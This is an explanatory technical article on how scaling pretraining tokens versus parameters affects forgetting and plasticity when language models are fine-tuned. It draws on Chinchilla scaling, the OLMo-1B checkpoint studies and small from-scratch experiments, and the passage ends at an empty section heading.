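# Pretraining tokens versus parameters: how each changes what fine-tuning does to a language model

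## Two ways to scale a model, and what fine-tuning can change

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers usually train one in two stages. During pretraining, an optimizer adjusts the network's weights to reduce its prediction error, called the pretraining loss, on billions or trillions of tokens of general text and code. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter stage that adjusts the same weights to fit a chosen dataset, such as instructions with good answers, programs, or mathematics problems.

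A developer with more computing power can scale up pretraining by giving the network more weights or by training it on more tokens. Either one lowers the pretraining loss, but neither necessarily improves the fine-tuned model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, did worse after instruction tuning when it was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens than when it was pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Researchers still disagree about whether the extra tokens caused the decline.

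The parameter count, N, is the number of trained weights in a model. Headline sizes such as 8B normally include the embedding table, which stores one vector for each entry in the vocabulary, but some scaling studies leave it out. The difference is large in a small model. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, a vocabulary of 151,000 entries takes about 155 million weights, about half of a 300-million-parameter model. The token count, D, is the number of tokens the model processes in pretraining, including repeats. Tokens per parameter is D divided by N.

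### The compute-optimal ratio

The usual reference point for that ratio is 20. It comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 models to find the best way of spending a fixed amount of computing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a budget of C operations buys any combination for which 6ND = C: a large model that sees little text, or a small one that sees a lot. One of their three methods was to fit the final losses of the runs with a formula:

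L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that no model can remove, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. The best split of a fixed compute budget is the point where moving a little compute between parameters and tokens no longer lowers the loss, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If the two exponents are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget, D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). With exponents of about 0.35, this ratio is 20 when B is about 2.85 times A, according to a derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

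Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens and one with 10 billion on 205 billion. To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

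Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula has slightly unequal exponents, so the best ratio rises by about a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the optimum at 10 to 12 on newer web data. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports almost no change in loss between 20 and 40, so 20 is not a sharp threshold. An overtrained model is one pretrained well beyond about 20 tokens per parameter, whether or not the extra training does any harm.

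### Why small models get so many tokens

The calculation above counts only the compute used in training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) also counts the compute used to serve the model. A model takes about 6N operations for each training token and 2N for each token it later processes or generates for a user, so a smaller model needs less compute whenever it is used. In the paper's example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Serving them with that model would take 2 × 13 billion × 2 trillion, or 5.2 × 10²² operations. A 7-billion-parameter model would take 2.8 × 10²², which saves 2.4 × 10²², but it needs about 0.7 × 10²² more operations in training to reach the same loss. The net saving is 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17% of the total.

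This is only worthwhile if the loss keeps falling. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found no plateau, though only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, reached 10,000. But the loss fell more slowly than a formula fitted at ordinary ratios would predict.

A newer reason to overtrain is repeated sampling, in which a system draws several answers and succeeds if any of them is right. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same serving budget, enough for one attempt by a 901-million-parameter model or 27 attempts by a 37-million-parameter model. With equal training compute, the best overtrained model beat the best compute-optimal one on all eight tasks. Overtraining still helped after fine-tuning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, an overtrained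 model with 149 million parameters solved 56.1%, while a compute-optimal one with 901 million solved 29.0%. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters was somewhat lower for fine-tuned models than for base models, but still far above 20. Much of the advantage comes from the extra attempts, so the result is better evidence about compute efficiency than about how well overtrained weights respond to fine-tuning.

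Developers of small models now extend pretraining much further than most of these experiments did. A team at Alibaba describes a model for phones in its *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026). Liquid AI, which builds models for laptops, phones and other small devices, gives its token counts in *LFM2.5-350M* (2026), *LFM2.5-230M* (2026) and *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B*.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Token count from |
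|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,875 | Springer and colleagues |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | about 34 trillion | about 13,100 | Liquid AI |
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 0.3 billion | about 4.1 trillion | about 13,700 | *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* |
| LFM2.5-350M | 0.35 billion | 28 trillion | about 80,000 | Liquid AI |
| LFM2.5-230M | 0.23 billion | 19 trillion | about 82,600 | Liquid AI |

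These ratios are the reported token counts divided by the reported parameter counts. Alibaba's Qwen3 series probably belongs in the same range. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a competing small model, gives 36 trillion training tokens for the series, and if the 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on all of them, its ratio is 60,000. Readers comparing such figures may need to check whether they are tokens per parameter or multiples of the recommended 20. Roberts and colleagues list Llama-2-7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but 2 trillion tokens over 7 billion parameters is about 290 tokens per parameter, or about 14 times the recommendation.

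Four of the five models in the table lie beyond the range in which Sardana and colleagues checked that loss still falls, yet people fine-tune them. Liquid AI offers the 230-million-parameter model as a base for developers to adapt, and reports that a partner fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter model to over 95% reliability at calling software tools in a dialogue. So models trained at these token-to-parameter ratios can still learn. To know whether fewer pretraining tokens would have made them learn better, or lose less, during fine-tuning, one would have to compare them with otherwise identical models whose pretraining stopped earlier.

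### Forgetting, plasticity and the frontier between them

A fine-tuning recipe specifies the dataset, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Forgetting is the rise in pretraining loss, or the fall in general benchmark scores, that fine-tuning causes. Studies of whether long pretraining harms fine-tuning may measure forgetting under one recipe, learning under one budget, or the trade-off between learning and forgetting across many recipes. The ranking of two models can depend on which of these a study measures.

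Short and Long are two hypothetical models of the same size. Long was pretrained on ten times as many tokens, and its pretraining loss is 2.80, compared with 3.00 for Short. An experimenter fine-tunes both on the same data for 1,000 steps, at three learning rates.

| Learning rate | Short: fine-tuning loss | Short: forgetting | Long: fine-tuning loss | Long: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.60 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.05 |
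| Middle | 1.40 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| High | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Long forgets more than Short under any one fine-tuning recipe. At the middle learning rate, Long loses 0.40 and Short loses 0.10. A model's sensitivity is how much pretrained performance it loses for a weight change of a given size or under a fixed fine-tuning recipe. Springer and colleagues measured it both ways, by adding random noise of a set strength to the weights and by fine-tuning at a set learning rate.

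Plasticity is how well a model learns new data under a fixed training budget. Here Long is more plastic in every row, since it reaches a lower fine-tuning loss after 1,000 steps. Some experiments find that models lose plasticity as pretraining goes on, but this failure can occur without forgetting, and vice versa.

Neither measure accounts for the user's ability to choose the learning rate, but the learning-forgetting frontier does. It is the least forgetting attainable at each fine-tuning loss, across all the fine-tuning settings tried. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) use it as their main measure in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. To reach a fine-tuning loss of 1.40, Long can use the low rate and forget 0.05, while Short needs the middle rate and forgets 0.10. To reach 1.20, Long forgets 0.40 and Short only 0.30. The two frontiers cross, so the better starting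 point depends on how much new learning the user wants.

Comparisons between models also depend on whether one measures the rise in pretraining loss or its final level. Catastrophic overtraining, a term Springer and colleagues introduced, concerns the level. It occurs when more pretraining makes a model perform worse after a later modification such as fine-tuning, and the inflection point is the token budget beyond which this happens. At the middle rate, Long ends with a pretraining loss of 3.20 and Short with 3.10, so the extra pretraining has hurt under that recipe. At an equal fine-tuning loss of 1.20, however, Long has the lower pretraining loss, 3.20 against Short's 3.30, even though it has forgotten more. Watts and colleagues also plot the level, so a base model's lower starting loss counts in its favour on their frontier.

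### Distance and curvature

A standard approximation, which Watts and colleagues use to motivate their experiments, splits forgetting into two factors. Write θ for the pretrained weights and Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Close to θ, the pretraining loss is roughly

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient, the slope of the loss at θ, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes as the weights move. Long pretraining should leave the slope close to zero, so the middle term drops out. Taking L(θ) from both sides leaves

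forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ, with κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖²

Forgetting is about half the squared distance the weights move, times the curvature of the loss in that direction. Sharpness is the general term for how steeply the loss curves upward around the current weights.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and the loss had a curvature of 40 along the first and 0.4 along the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 would raise the loss by ½ × 0.1² × 40 = 0.20, while moving the second by the same amount would raise it by 0.002. Doubling the first move to 0.2 would quadruple the increase to 0.80. If further pretraining raised the first curvature from 40 to 60, a move of 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.30, and the fine-tuner would have to shorten the move to about 0.082 to bring the increase back to 0.20. A smaller learning rate may do that, but the model might learn less from fine-tuning.

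The approximation becomes inaccurate for large moves, because the curvature at θ is little help in predicting the loss far away. Suppose a loss rises with distance x as 0.4 × (1 − e^(−50x²)), so its curvature at the start is 40. At a distance of 0.1, the true rise is 0.16 and the approximation gives 0.20, which is a tolerable error. At 0.5, the true rise is 0.40 and the approximation gives 5.0. If the loss instead rose steeply further out, the approximation would be too low there.

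It also breaks down if the slope at θ is not near zero, especially for small moves, because the slope term shrinks in proportion to the distance and the curvature term in proportion to its square. With a slope of 0.1 along the move and a curvature of 40, the two terms are equal at a distance of 0.005, and below that the slope term is larger. Watts and colleagues justify dropping the slope by the large number of pretraining steps. Springer and colleagues remark that pretraining on web-scale data rarely converges, so the assumption needs checking in each case. In practice, as Watts and colleagues acknowledge, a developer also does not know during pretraining which direction a later user's fine-tuning will take.

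### Learning-rate schedules

The pretraining learning rate changes during the run. Nearly every schedule begins with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero to a peak. Three schedules are common after the warmup. A cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, so that at a fraction t of the run the rate is the peak times f + (1 − f)(1 + cos πt)/2, where f is the fraction of the peak that remains at the end. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the peak for most of the run and lowers the rate only in the last part. A constant schedule holds the peak until the end, which Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) call warmup-stable-only in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

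Learning-rate decay means lowering the step size towards the end of pretraining. According to Yano and colleagues, developers usually decay the learning rate to between zero and 10% of its peak, and they choose the schedule based on how well the base model performs before fine-tuning.

With a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a final value of 10% of the peak, the schedules differ widely for most of the run. Three quarters of the way through, the cosine rate has dropped to about 7 × 10⁻⁵, while a warmup-stable-decay run that decays only in the last fifth is still at 3 × 10⁻⁴. Both finish at 3 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the constant schedule's final rate. Real recipes combine these schedules. The recipe in the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* holds the learning rate at 3 × 10⁻⁴ for about 3 trillion tokens and at 1 × 10⁻⁴ for another 800 billion. It then runs two cosine stages that each start from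 4 × 10⁻⁵ and together cover the last 300 billion tokens, about 7% of the total.

### Comparisons that change more than one thing

Parameter count, token count and schedule are hard to vary one at a time. Suppose researchers train models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each and find that the larger one forgets less. The token count is the same, but tokens per parameter fall from 300 to about 43. The larger model may forget less because of its size, or because it is much less overtrained.

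When the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, larger models also train on more text, so comparing them can't show what extra parameters do alone. Watts and colleagues compare models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters at about 800 tokens per parameter, or roughly 16 billion tokens for the smallest and 120 billion for the largest. This suits their purpose, which is to see whether a change of optimizer still helps at larger sizes. Training models of several sizes at several token counts each can separate the effects of parameters and tokens, but it requires many more runs.

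Saving checkpoints during a single run takes little extra compute, but if the learning rate decays, a later checkpoint has both seen more tokens and trained at a lower rate. Its greater fragility could come from either. Springer and colleagues point this out about their own OLMo-1B comparison. Mid-run measurements have misled the field before for the same reason. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised developers to put most new compute into larger models, with only 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of that advice to losses measured partway through long cosine schedules, when the learning rate is still high and the loss is worse than a run scheduled for that length could achieve. This made training on less data seem less effective than it was.

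The remedy is to give every token budget its own complete learning-rate schedule. Even then, the number of tokens trained at low learning rates grows with D. The last quarter of a cosine run covers 1 billion tokens in a 4-billion-token run and 32 billion in a 128-billion-token run.

Comparisons between a developer's successive releases are even weaker evidence. LFM2-350M scored 18.2 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and LFM2.5-350M scored 40.7. Liquid AI had increased pretraining from 10 to 28 trillion tokens but had also added large-scale reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra tokens.

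### Reuse or damage

Losses and benchmark scores measure what a model does but don't show how it does it. Researchers can sometimes look inside the model and find a mechanism, which is an identifiable set of components that performs a particular computation. For example, a set of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one position in a text to another, might fetch a name from an earlier sentence. If pretraining has already built a mechanism that a new task needs, fine-tuning may only have to strengthen or redirect it. Mechanism reuse is when fine-tuning produces new behaviour from an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

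The central question is whether more pretraining leaves mechanisms that fine-tuning can reuse, or mechanisms that fine-tuning breaks more easily.

Both could be true of the same model. Reuse plausibly shortens the move a task requires, while fragility would show up as higher curvature, though this needs testing. Suppose a briefly pretrained model has to move 0.2 to learn a task, in a direction with curvature 10. It forgets 0.20. A longer-pretrained model already has a suitable mechanism and has to move only 0.1, but the curvature there is 60, so it forgets 0.30. If the curvature had risen only to 30, it would have forgotten 0.15, less than the briefly pretrained model. If the fine-tuning recipe instead moves the longer-pretrained model the full 0.2 at curvature 60, it forgets 1.20, mostly because of movement the task didn't require.

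## Fine-tuning OLMo-1B after 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

Most developers publish only the final weights of a language model, so outsiders cannot fine-tune an earlier version for comparison. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, also publishes checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of its OLMo models, and the LLM360 project did the same for Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six checkpoints from each of the OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and Amber pretraining runs. Checkpoints from the same run have the same number of parameters but differ in how many tokens they were trained on.

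The OLMo-1B checkpoints had processed 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.35 and 3.09 trillion tokens. The paper mainly compares the last two, which it rounds to 2.3 and 3 trillion.

### Recipes and tests

Springer's team used three sets of fine-tuning data. Anthropic-HH has about 180,000 instructions, each with a reply people preferred and one they rejected. The team trained only on the preferred replies. TULU is a mixture of instruction datasets with 490,000 examples, of which the team used a random 200,000. LLaVA adds image understanding to a text model in two stages. The first trains a small adapter between a vision model and the language model, and the second trains the language model to follow instructions about images.

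A comparison at a single learning rate could favour one checkpoint by accident. *Experiment 950*, a log from the Marin open-model project, describes an 8-billion-parameter model that had good general scores but followed instructions badly after fine-tuning with a recipe that worked well on OLMo and Llama 3. Much of the problem disappeared when a researcher tried far higher learning rates, though the team also fixed some formatting bugs. Springer and colleagues guarded against this by tuning the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. They tried seven rates from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for instruction tuning and five for the second stage of LLaVA. They kept the rate that scored best on the target task and averaged the results of three fine-tuning runs.

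For instruction tuning, the target score was AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge, here the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct, prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The reference answers usually come from GPT-4, but models this weak almost never beat them, so the team instead used answers from a model of the same architecture, fine-tuned on the same data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. A score of 50% therefore means parity with that model, and scores can't be compared across architectures or datasets. For LLaVA, the target score was the average of five tests of image understanding.

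The team also measured general ability on what they say are ten benchmarks, though they list eight. These include ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with an easy and a hard part; PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects; HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage; and Winogrande, another test of common sense.

### Results at one billion parameters

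Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B keeps improving on every benchmark in the study as pretraining continues. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scores up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one and about 2% lower on ARC, with similar drops on HellaSwag and PIQA. It performs about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining brought no benefit for this use. Springer and colleagues report the same pattern on AlpacaEval and the general benchmarks after tuning on TULU, but they plot those results without stating the size of the drop in the text.

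ARC tests an ability the base model already had. The base model was still improving, so the fall on ARC must mean that fine-tuning damaged this ability more in the later checkpoint. The fall on AlpacaEval is harder to interpret, because a good answer requires both the conversational style of the fine-tuning data and knowledge from pretraining. The later checkpoint might have learned the style less well, which would be a loss of plasticity, or it might have learned it equally well but lost more of its knowledge. The loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations would help distinguish these explanations, but AlpacaEval was the only measure of the target task.

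With LLaVA, by contrast, the fine-tuned model's image-understanding score keeps rising up to the last pretraining checkpoint. On general benchmarks, however, the fine-tuned model falls further behind the base model with more pretraining. The gap widens on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, and on PIQA it widens so much that the fine-tuned score itself falls, which is the only one of these results that counts as catastrophic overtraining.

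A developer might still prefer the later checkpoint for image tasks. Springer's team chose the learning rate that maximised the image score, without considering its effect on PIQA or ARC. Since the later checkpoint reaches a higher image score, it might match the earlier checkpoint's score at a lower learning rate and forget less. The paper doesn't compare how much the two checkpoints forget at equal image scores, although its appendix plots the scores at every learning rate.

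### How much rests on the last checkpoint

A decline of 2% or 3% is small, but the base model's gain over the same stretch is probably smaller. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compares two versions of OLMo-2-1B, a newer model of the same size. The version trained on 210 billion tokens averages 43.0% on 16 benchmarks, and the version the Allen Institute trained on 4 trillion averages 45.8%. That is a gain of 2.8 points from 19 times the tokens, or about 0.7 points per doubling. At that rate, going from 2.35 to 3.09 trillion tokens, which is 0.4 of a doubling, would add about a quarter of a point. This estimate is rough because the model and benchmarks differ from those in the OLMo-1B experiment, but it suggests that fine-tuning would only have to lower the score slightly more at 3 trillion tokens than at 2.3 trillion to cancel the gain.

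Small errors also matter. Springer and colleagues place the inflection point for OLMo-1B at about 2.5 trillion tokens, but they tested no checkpoints between 2.35 and 3.09 trillion, and only the last checkpoint shows the decline.

The three fine-tuning runs and the error bars in the main plots reflect only the randomness of fine-tuning, not of pretraining, because there was only one OLMo-1B pretraining run. Its last checkpoint may have been a poor starting point by chance. Fine-tuning several neighbouring checkpoints from the end of the run would test this with little compute, but repeating the comparison on a second pretraining run would be a better test.

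*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 family, describes the newer OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 4,000 per parameter. After the full OLMo 2 instruction-tuning recipe, it was competitive with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models of comparable size. So a model trained on that many tokens per parameter can still be fine-tuned successfully. We can't tell whether the last trillion tokens helped or hurt, though, without applying the same recipe to an earlier checkpoint.

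The comparison is also limited because the checkpoints come from a single run with a decaying learning rate, so they differ in learning rate as well as in token count. Springer and colleagues remove this confound in separate experiments on much smaller models that they trained from scratch. The cause of the decline in OLMo-1B itself has not been established.

### No decline at seven billion parameters

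Under the same fine-tuning and evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no catastrophic overtraining at budgets up to 3 trillion tokens. The last OLMo-2-7B checkpoint the team lists was trained on 3.9 trillion tokens, but they don't discuss it separately in their summary. They also plot results for Amber up to 1.3 trillion tokens and report no decline for it in the text.

| Model | Tokens at last checkpoint | Tokens per parameter | Decline that Springer and colleagues report |
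|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 3.09 trillion | about 2,600 to 3,100 | After Anthropic-HH and TULU; on some general benchmarks after LLaVA |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.9 trillion | about 560 | None up to 3 trillion tokens |
| Amber | 1.3 trillion | about 190 | None stated |

For OLMo-1B the lower ratio uses all 1.18 billion weights, embeddings included, and the higher one uses the nominal 1 billion.

The OLMo-2-7B result is evidence against the idea that models of every size become fragile after about 2.5 trillion tokens. It does not show that extra parameters protect a model, because at 3 trillion tokens the 7-billion-parameter model had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B reached a similar ratio after half a trillion tokens, long before it declined. If this ratio is what matters, OLMo-2-7B should not decline until much later. To match the ratio of the last OLMo-1B checkpoint, it would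 need 18 to 22 trillion tokens, about five times as many as it had at the last checkpoint in the study. The small models from Liquid AI and Alibaba, with at least 13,000 tokens per parameter, would already be far past the point of decline.

It is also possible that the larger model does become more sensitive to fine-tuning, but that its gains from further pretraining mask the effect. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports difficulty improving the 1-billion-parameter model with more tokens and suggests that it may lack capacity. If a 7-billion-parameter model still gains more from each extra trillion tokens, it can forget more during fine-tuning and still improve overall. Comparing base and fine-tuned scores at successive checkpoints would test this, since the gap between them could widen even while the fine-tuned score rises.

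The two OLMo models were also at different stages of their learning-rate schedules at 3 trillion tokens. The OLMo 2 developers planned the 7-billion-parameter model's schedule for 5 trillion tokens and stopped it at 4 trillion, so its learning rate was still well above its planned final value, while OLMo-1B was at the end of its run. A comparison between them therefore varies model size, the ratio of tokens to parameters, the data and the stage of the learning-rate schedule together.

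The paper's general claims are broader than this evidence. In the abstract of an early workshop version, Springer and colleagues called catastrophic overtraining "both fundamental and universal". They later dropped the phrase, but the introduction to the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML still describes the effect as emerging consistently across a range of models and tasks. The main text of that version also leaves out the summary that stated the 7-billion-parameter result. The public checkpoints show only that one 1-billion-parameter model did worse at the end of its run than shortly before, after two kinds of instruction tuning and, on some benchmarks, after image tuning.

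### What fine-tuning adds at each checkpoint

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) had already fine-tuned checkpoints from the same OLMo-1B run to find out what a model learns in pretraining and what it learns only in fine-tuning. They trained each checkpoint separately on four tasks, with 6,000 examples per task: summarising news articles, writing a question to fit a given answer, recognising paraphrases, and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither). They also instruction-tuned each checkpoint on a later version of TULU.

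They first tested the base checkpoints with four worked examples in each prompt, and found two groups of tasks. On tasks such as HellaSwag, the base model improves early in pretraining and levels off by about step 342,000, or 1.4 trillion tokens. On others, it never improves. These include MNLI (inference), XSum (news summarization) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

Fine-tuning affected the two groups very differently. The table shows the resulting average change in score, in points out of 100. The token counts are calculated from the step numbers and the token counts that Springer and colleagues list for checkpoints of the same run.

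| Pretraining step | Tokens | Tasks the base model had learned | Tasks it had not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 billion | +4.8 | +6.2 |
| 18,000 | 75 billion | +4.8 | +14.9 |
| 342,000 | 1.4 trillion | +0.4 | +28.6 |
| 424,000 | 1.8 trillion | +1.0 | +29.7 |
| 505,000 | 2.1 trillion | +3.0 | +30.4 |
| 592,000 | 2.5 trillion | +2.7 | +29.7 |
| 738,000 | 3.1 trillion | +2.1 | +26.4 |
| Released model | about 3.1 trillion | −0.5 | +29.0 |

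Fine-tuning added little at any stage on tasks that the base model had learned. It added a lot on the other tasks, and the gain grew with more pretraining up to about 2 trillion tokens. The clearest case is MNLI, where the final base model gets 32.7% of the answers right, about what guessing among three labels would give, and the fine-tuned model gets 79.2%. The base score stays flat throughout pretraining, yet later checkpoints do better after fine-tuning. Sun and Dredze conclude that the model was improving throughout pretraining in a way that showed only after fine-tuning.

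One would expect this result if pretraining builds mechanisms that fine-tuning can reuse, but also if later checkpoints merely learn faster, since every checkpoint got the same three passes through the data. The authors mention that checkpoints may converge at different speeds, but they measured only task scores, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Sun and Dredze also measured forgetting. Models fine-tuned on a classification task, where the answer is a single label, lost an average of 61.4% of their base score on tasks that require writing text. Models fine-tuned on a writing task kept their classification scores, but those were mostly at chance to begin with and could hardly fall. Sun and Dredze say that the pattern holds regardless of the pretraining stage, which seems to contradict the idea that longer pretraining makes a model forget more. But fine-tuning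 on labels probably teaches a model to answer everything with a label, which would ruin its summaries at any checkpoint, however robust its knowledge was. The test is not sensitive enough to detect the 2% changes in the later study.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two sets of results agree on the main practical point, that the second half of pretraining did little to improve OLMo-1B after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues found that the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was level with the 1.5-trillion-token one after tuning on Anthropic-HH. Sun and Dredze report an average gain on unlearned tasks of 28.6 points at 1.4 trillion tokens and 29.0 for the released model. They describe this as diminishing returns and suggest that developers with little computing power could stop pretraining early.

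The disagreement is over whether the curve turns down at the end or only flattens, and the table gives mixed evidence. The gain on unlearned tasks falls by 4 points between 2.1 trillion tokens and step 738,000, the last checkpoint that Springer's team used, but the released model recovers most of that loss. The run was about 3 trillion tokens long, so the released model can hardly have trained much beyond step 738,000, yet the two differ by 2.6 points in each column, in opposite directions.

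The most likely explanation is noise. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned each checkpoint once per task, and they list the lack of repeated training runs among their limitations. If chance can move an average by 2.6 points, their table can't show whether there was a decline of 2% or 3%. Springer's team have better evidence because they averaged three runs, but the large difference between two nearly identical models is another reason to test several checkpoints from the end of pretraining.

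The fine-tuning recipes could also explain some of the difference. Sun and Dredze instruction-tuned every checkpoint at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, near the bottom of the range that Springer's team tried, which should move the weights less per step. But they used batches of 8 examples, while Springer's team used 256, so each pass through the data took 32 times as many steps. Neither paper reports how far the OLMo-1B weights moved, so we can't tell which fine-tuning changed them less.

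The target tasks also differ. MNLI questions have a narrow format and a right answer, and a model can go from chance to 79% on them while losing much of its other knowledge. AlpacaEval covers open-ended requests, where lost knowledge is more likely to show. A model pretrained for longer could therefore be a better starting point for learning MNLI but a worse one for becoming a general assistant. Both studies used the same pretraining run, so even where their results agree, the evidence comes from only one model.

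## Small models trained from scratch on up to 128 billion tokens

Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models to distinguish the effect of extra tokens from that of a lower final learning rate. They did a separate run for each token budget and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run.

The models have nominal sizes of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, and the token budgets range from 4 billion to 128 billion, each double the last. The text comes from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. In each run, the learning rate rose to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 10% of training, then decayed to zero on a cosine schedule. With batches of 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the shortest run took about 15,000 steps and the longest about 490,000. The table gives tokens per parameter at the nominal sizes.

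| Tokens | 15M model | 30M model | 90M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 267 | 133 | 44 |
| 8 billion | 533 | 267 | 89 |
| 16 billion | 1,067 | 533 | 178 |
| 32 billion | 2,133 | 1,067 | 356 |
| 64 billion | 4,267 | 2,133 | 711 |
| 128 billion | 8,533 | 4,267 | 1,422 |

Even the lowest ratio is more than twice the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, so all these models are overtrained to some degree. The 30M model passes OLMo-1B's final ratio of 2,600 to 3,100 somewhere between 64 and 128 billion tokens.

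The longer runs still spend more steps at low learning rates. This could matter because *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the growing fragility of pretrained models to learning-rate decay. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a longer run as a whole, including its longer decay.

The team measured forgetting by each model's perplexity on held-out C4 text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, but the plotted values are probably the loss itself, because the main plots leave out any fine-tuning learning rate that pushed the C4 value to 6 or above. A perplexity of 6 is a loss of 1.8, well below the loss of about 3.2 that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts for a 30-million-parameter model trained on 128 billion tokens. The conclusions are the same on either scale, because perplexity and loss rise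 and fall together, and if a model with a lower starting perplexity gains more perplexity than another, its loss must also have risen more.

### Random noise of a fixed size

The first test was to add random noise to the pretrained weights:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here N is a normal distribution, Σ describes how widely each layer's weights varied at initialization, and γ sets the strength of the noise. Springer and colleagues varied γ from 0.0025 to 0.04, so the strongest noise had 4% of the standard deviation of the initial weights. Since Σ doesn't depend on pretraining, models trained on 4 billion and 128 billion tokens received noise of the same size.

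At every noise level, the damage grew with the token budget. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity, meaning that a change of fixed size does more harm the longer the model has been pretrained. The loss after noise follows a U-shaped curve because it depends on both the base model's improvement and the damage. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the strong noise is twice as large as the mild noise, so it does four times the damage under the quadratic approximation.

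| Tokens | Base loss | Rise, mild noise | Loss after mild noise | Rise, strong noise | Loss after strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 3.60 | 0.010 | 3.610 | 0.04 | 3.64 |
| 8 billion | 3.50 | 0.015 | 3.515 | 0.06 | 3.56 |
| 16 billion | 3.42 | 0.020 | 3.440 | 0.08 | 3.50 |
| 32 billion | 3.36 | 0.030 | 3.390 | 0.12 | 3.48 |
| 64 billion | 3.32 | 0.045 | 3.365 | 0.18 | 3.50 |
| 128 billion | 3.29 | 0.060 | 3.350 | 0.24 | 3.53 |

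Under mild noise, the model trained on the most tokens is still the best. Under strong noise, the model trained on 32 billion tokens is the best, because each further doubling lowers the base loss by 0.03 or 0.04 but increases the damage by 0.06. In the measured curves, stronger noise also moves the inflection point to a lower token budget. The paper only plots these curves and doesn't state the token budgets at their inflection points.

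The evidence for progressive sensitivity is stronger here than in OLMo-1B, where the decline depended on a single final checkpoint. Each token budget has its own pretraining run, and if the budget had no effect, the chance that damage would increase with every step up in budget across six models would be 1 in 720.

The noise has a fixed absolute size, but the weights may grow or shrink during pretraining. If they grow, the noise is a smaller fraction of the weights in later models, so the test probably understates how much more sensitive those models are. If weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at each step, shrinks them, the test probably overstates the increase in sensitivity. Comparing weight sizes across budgets would show which applies.

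### Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate

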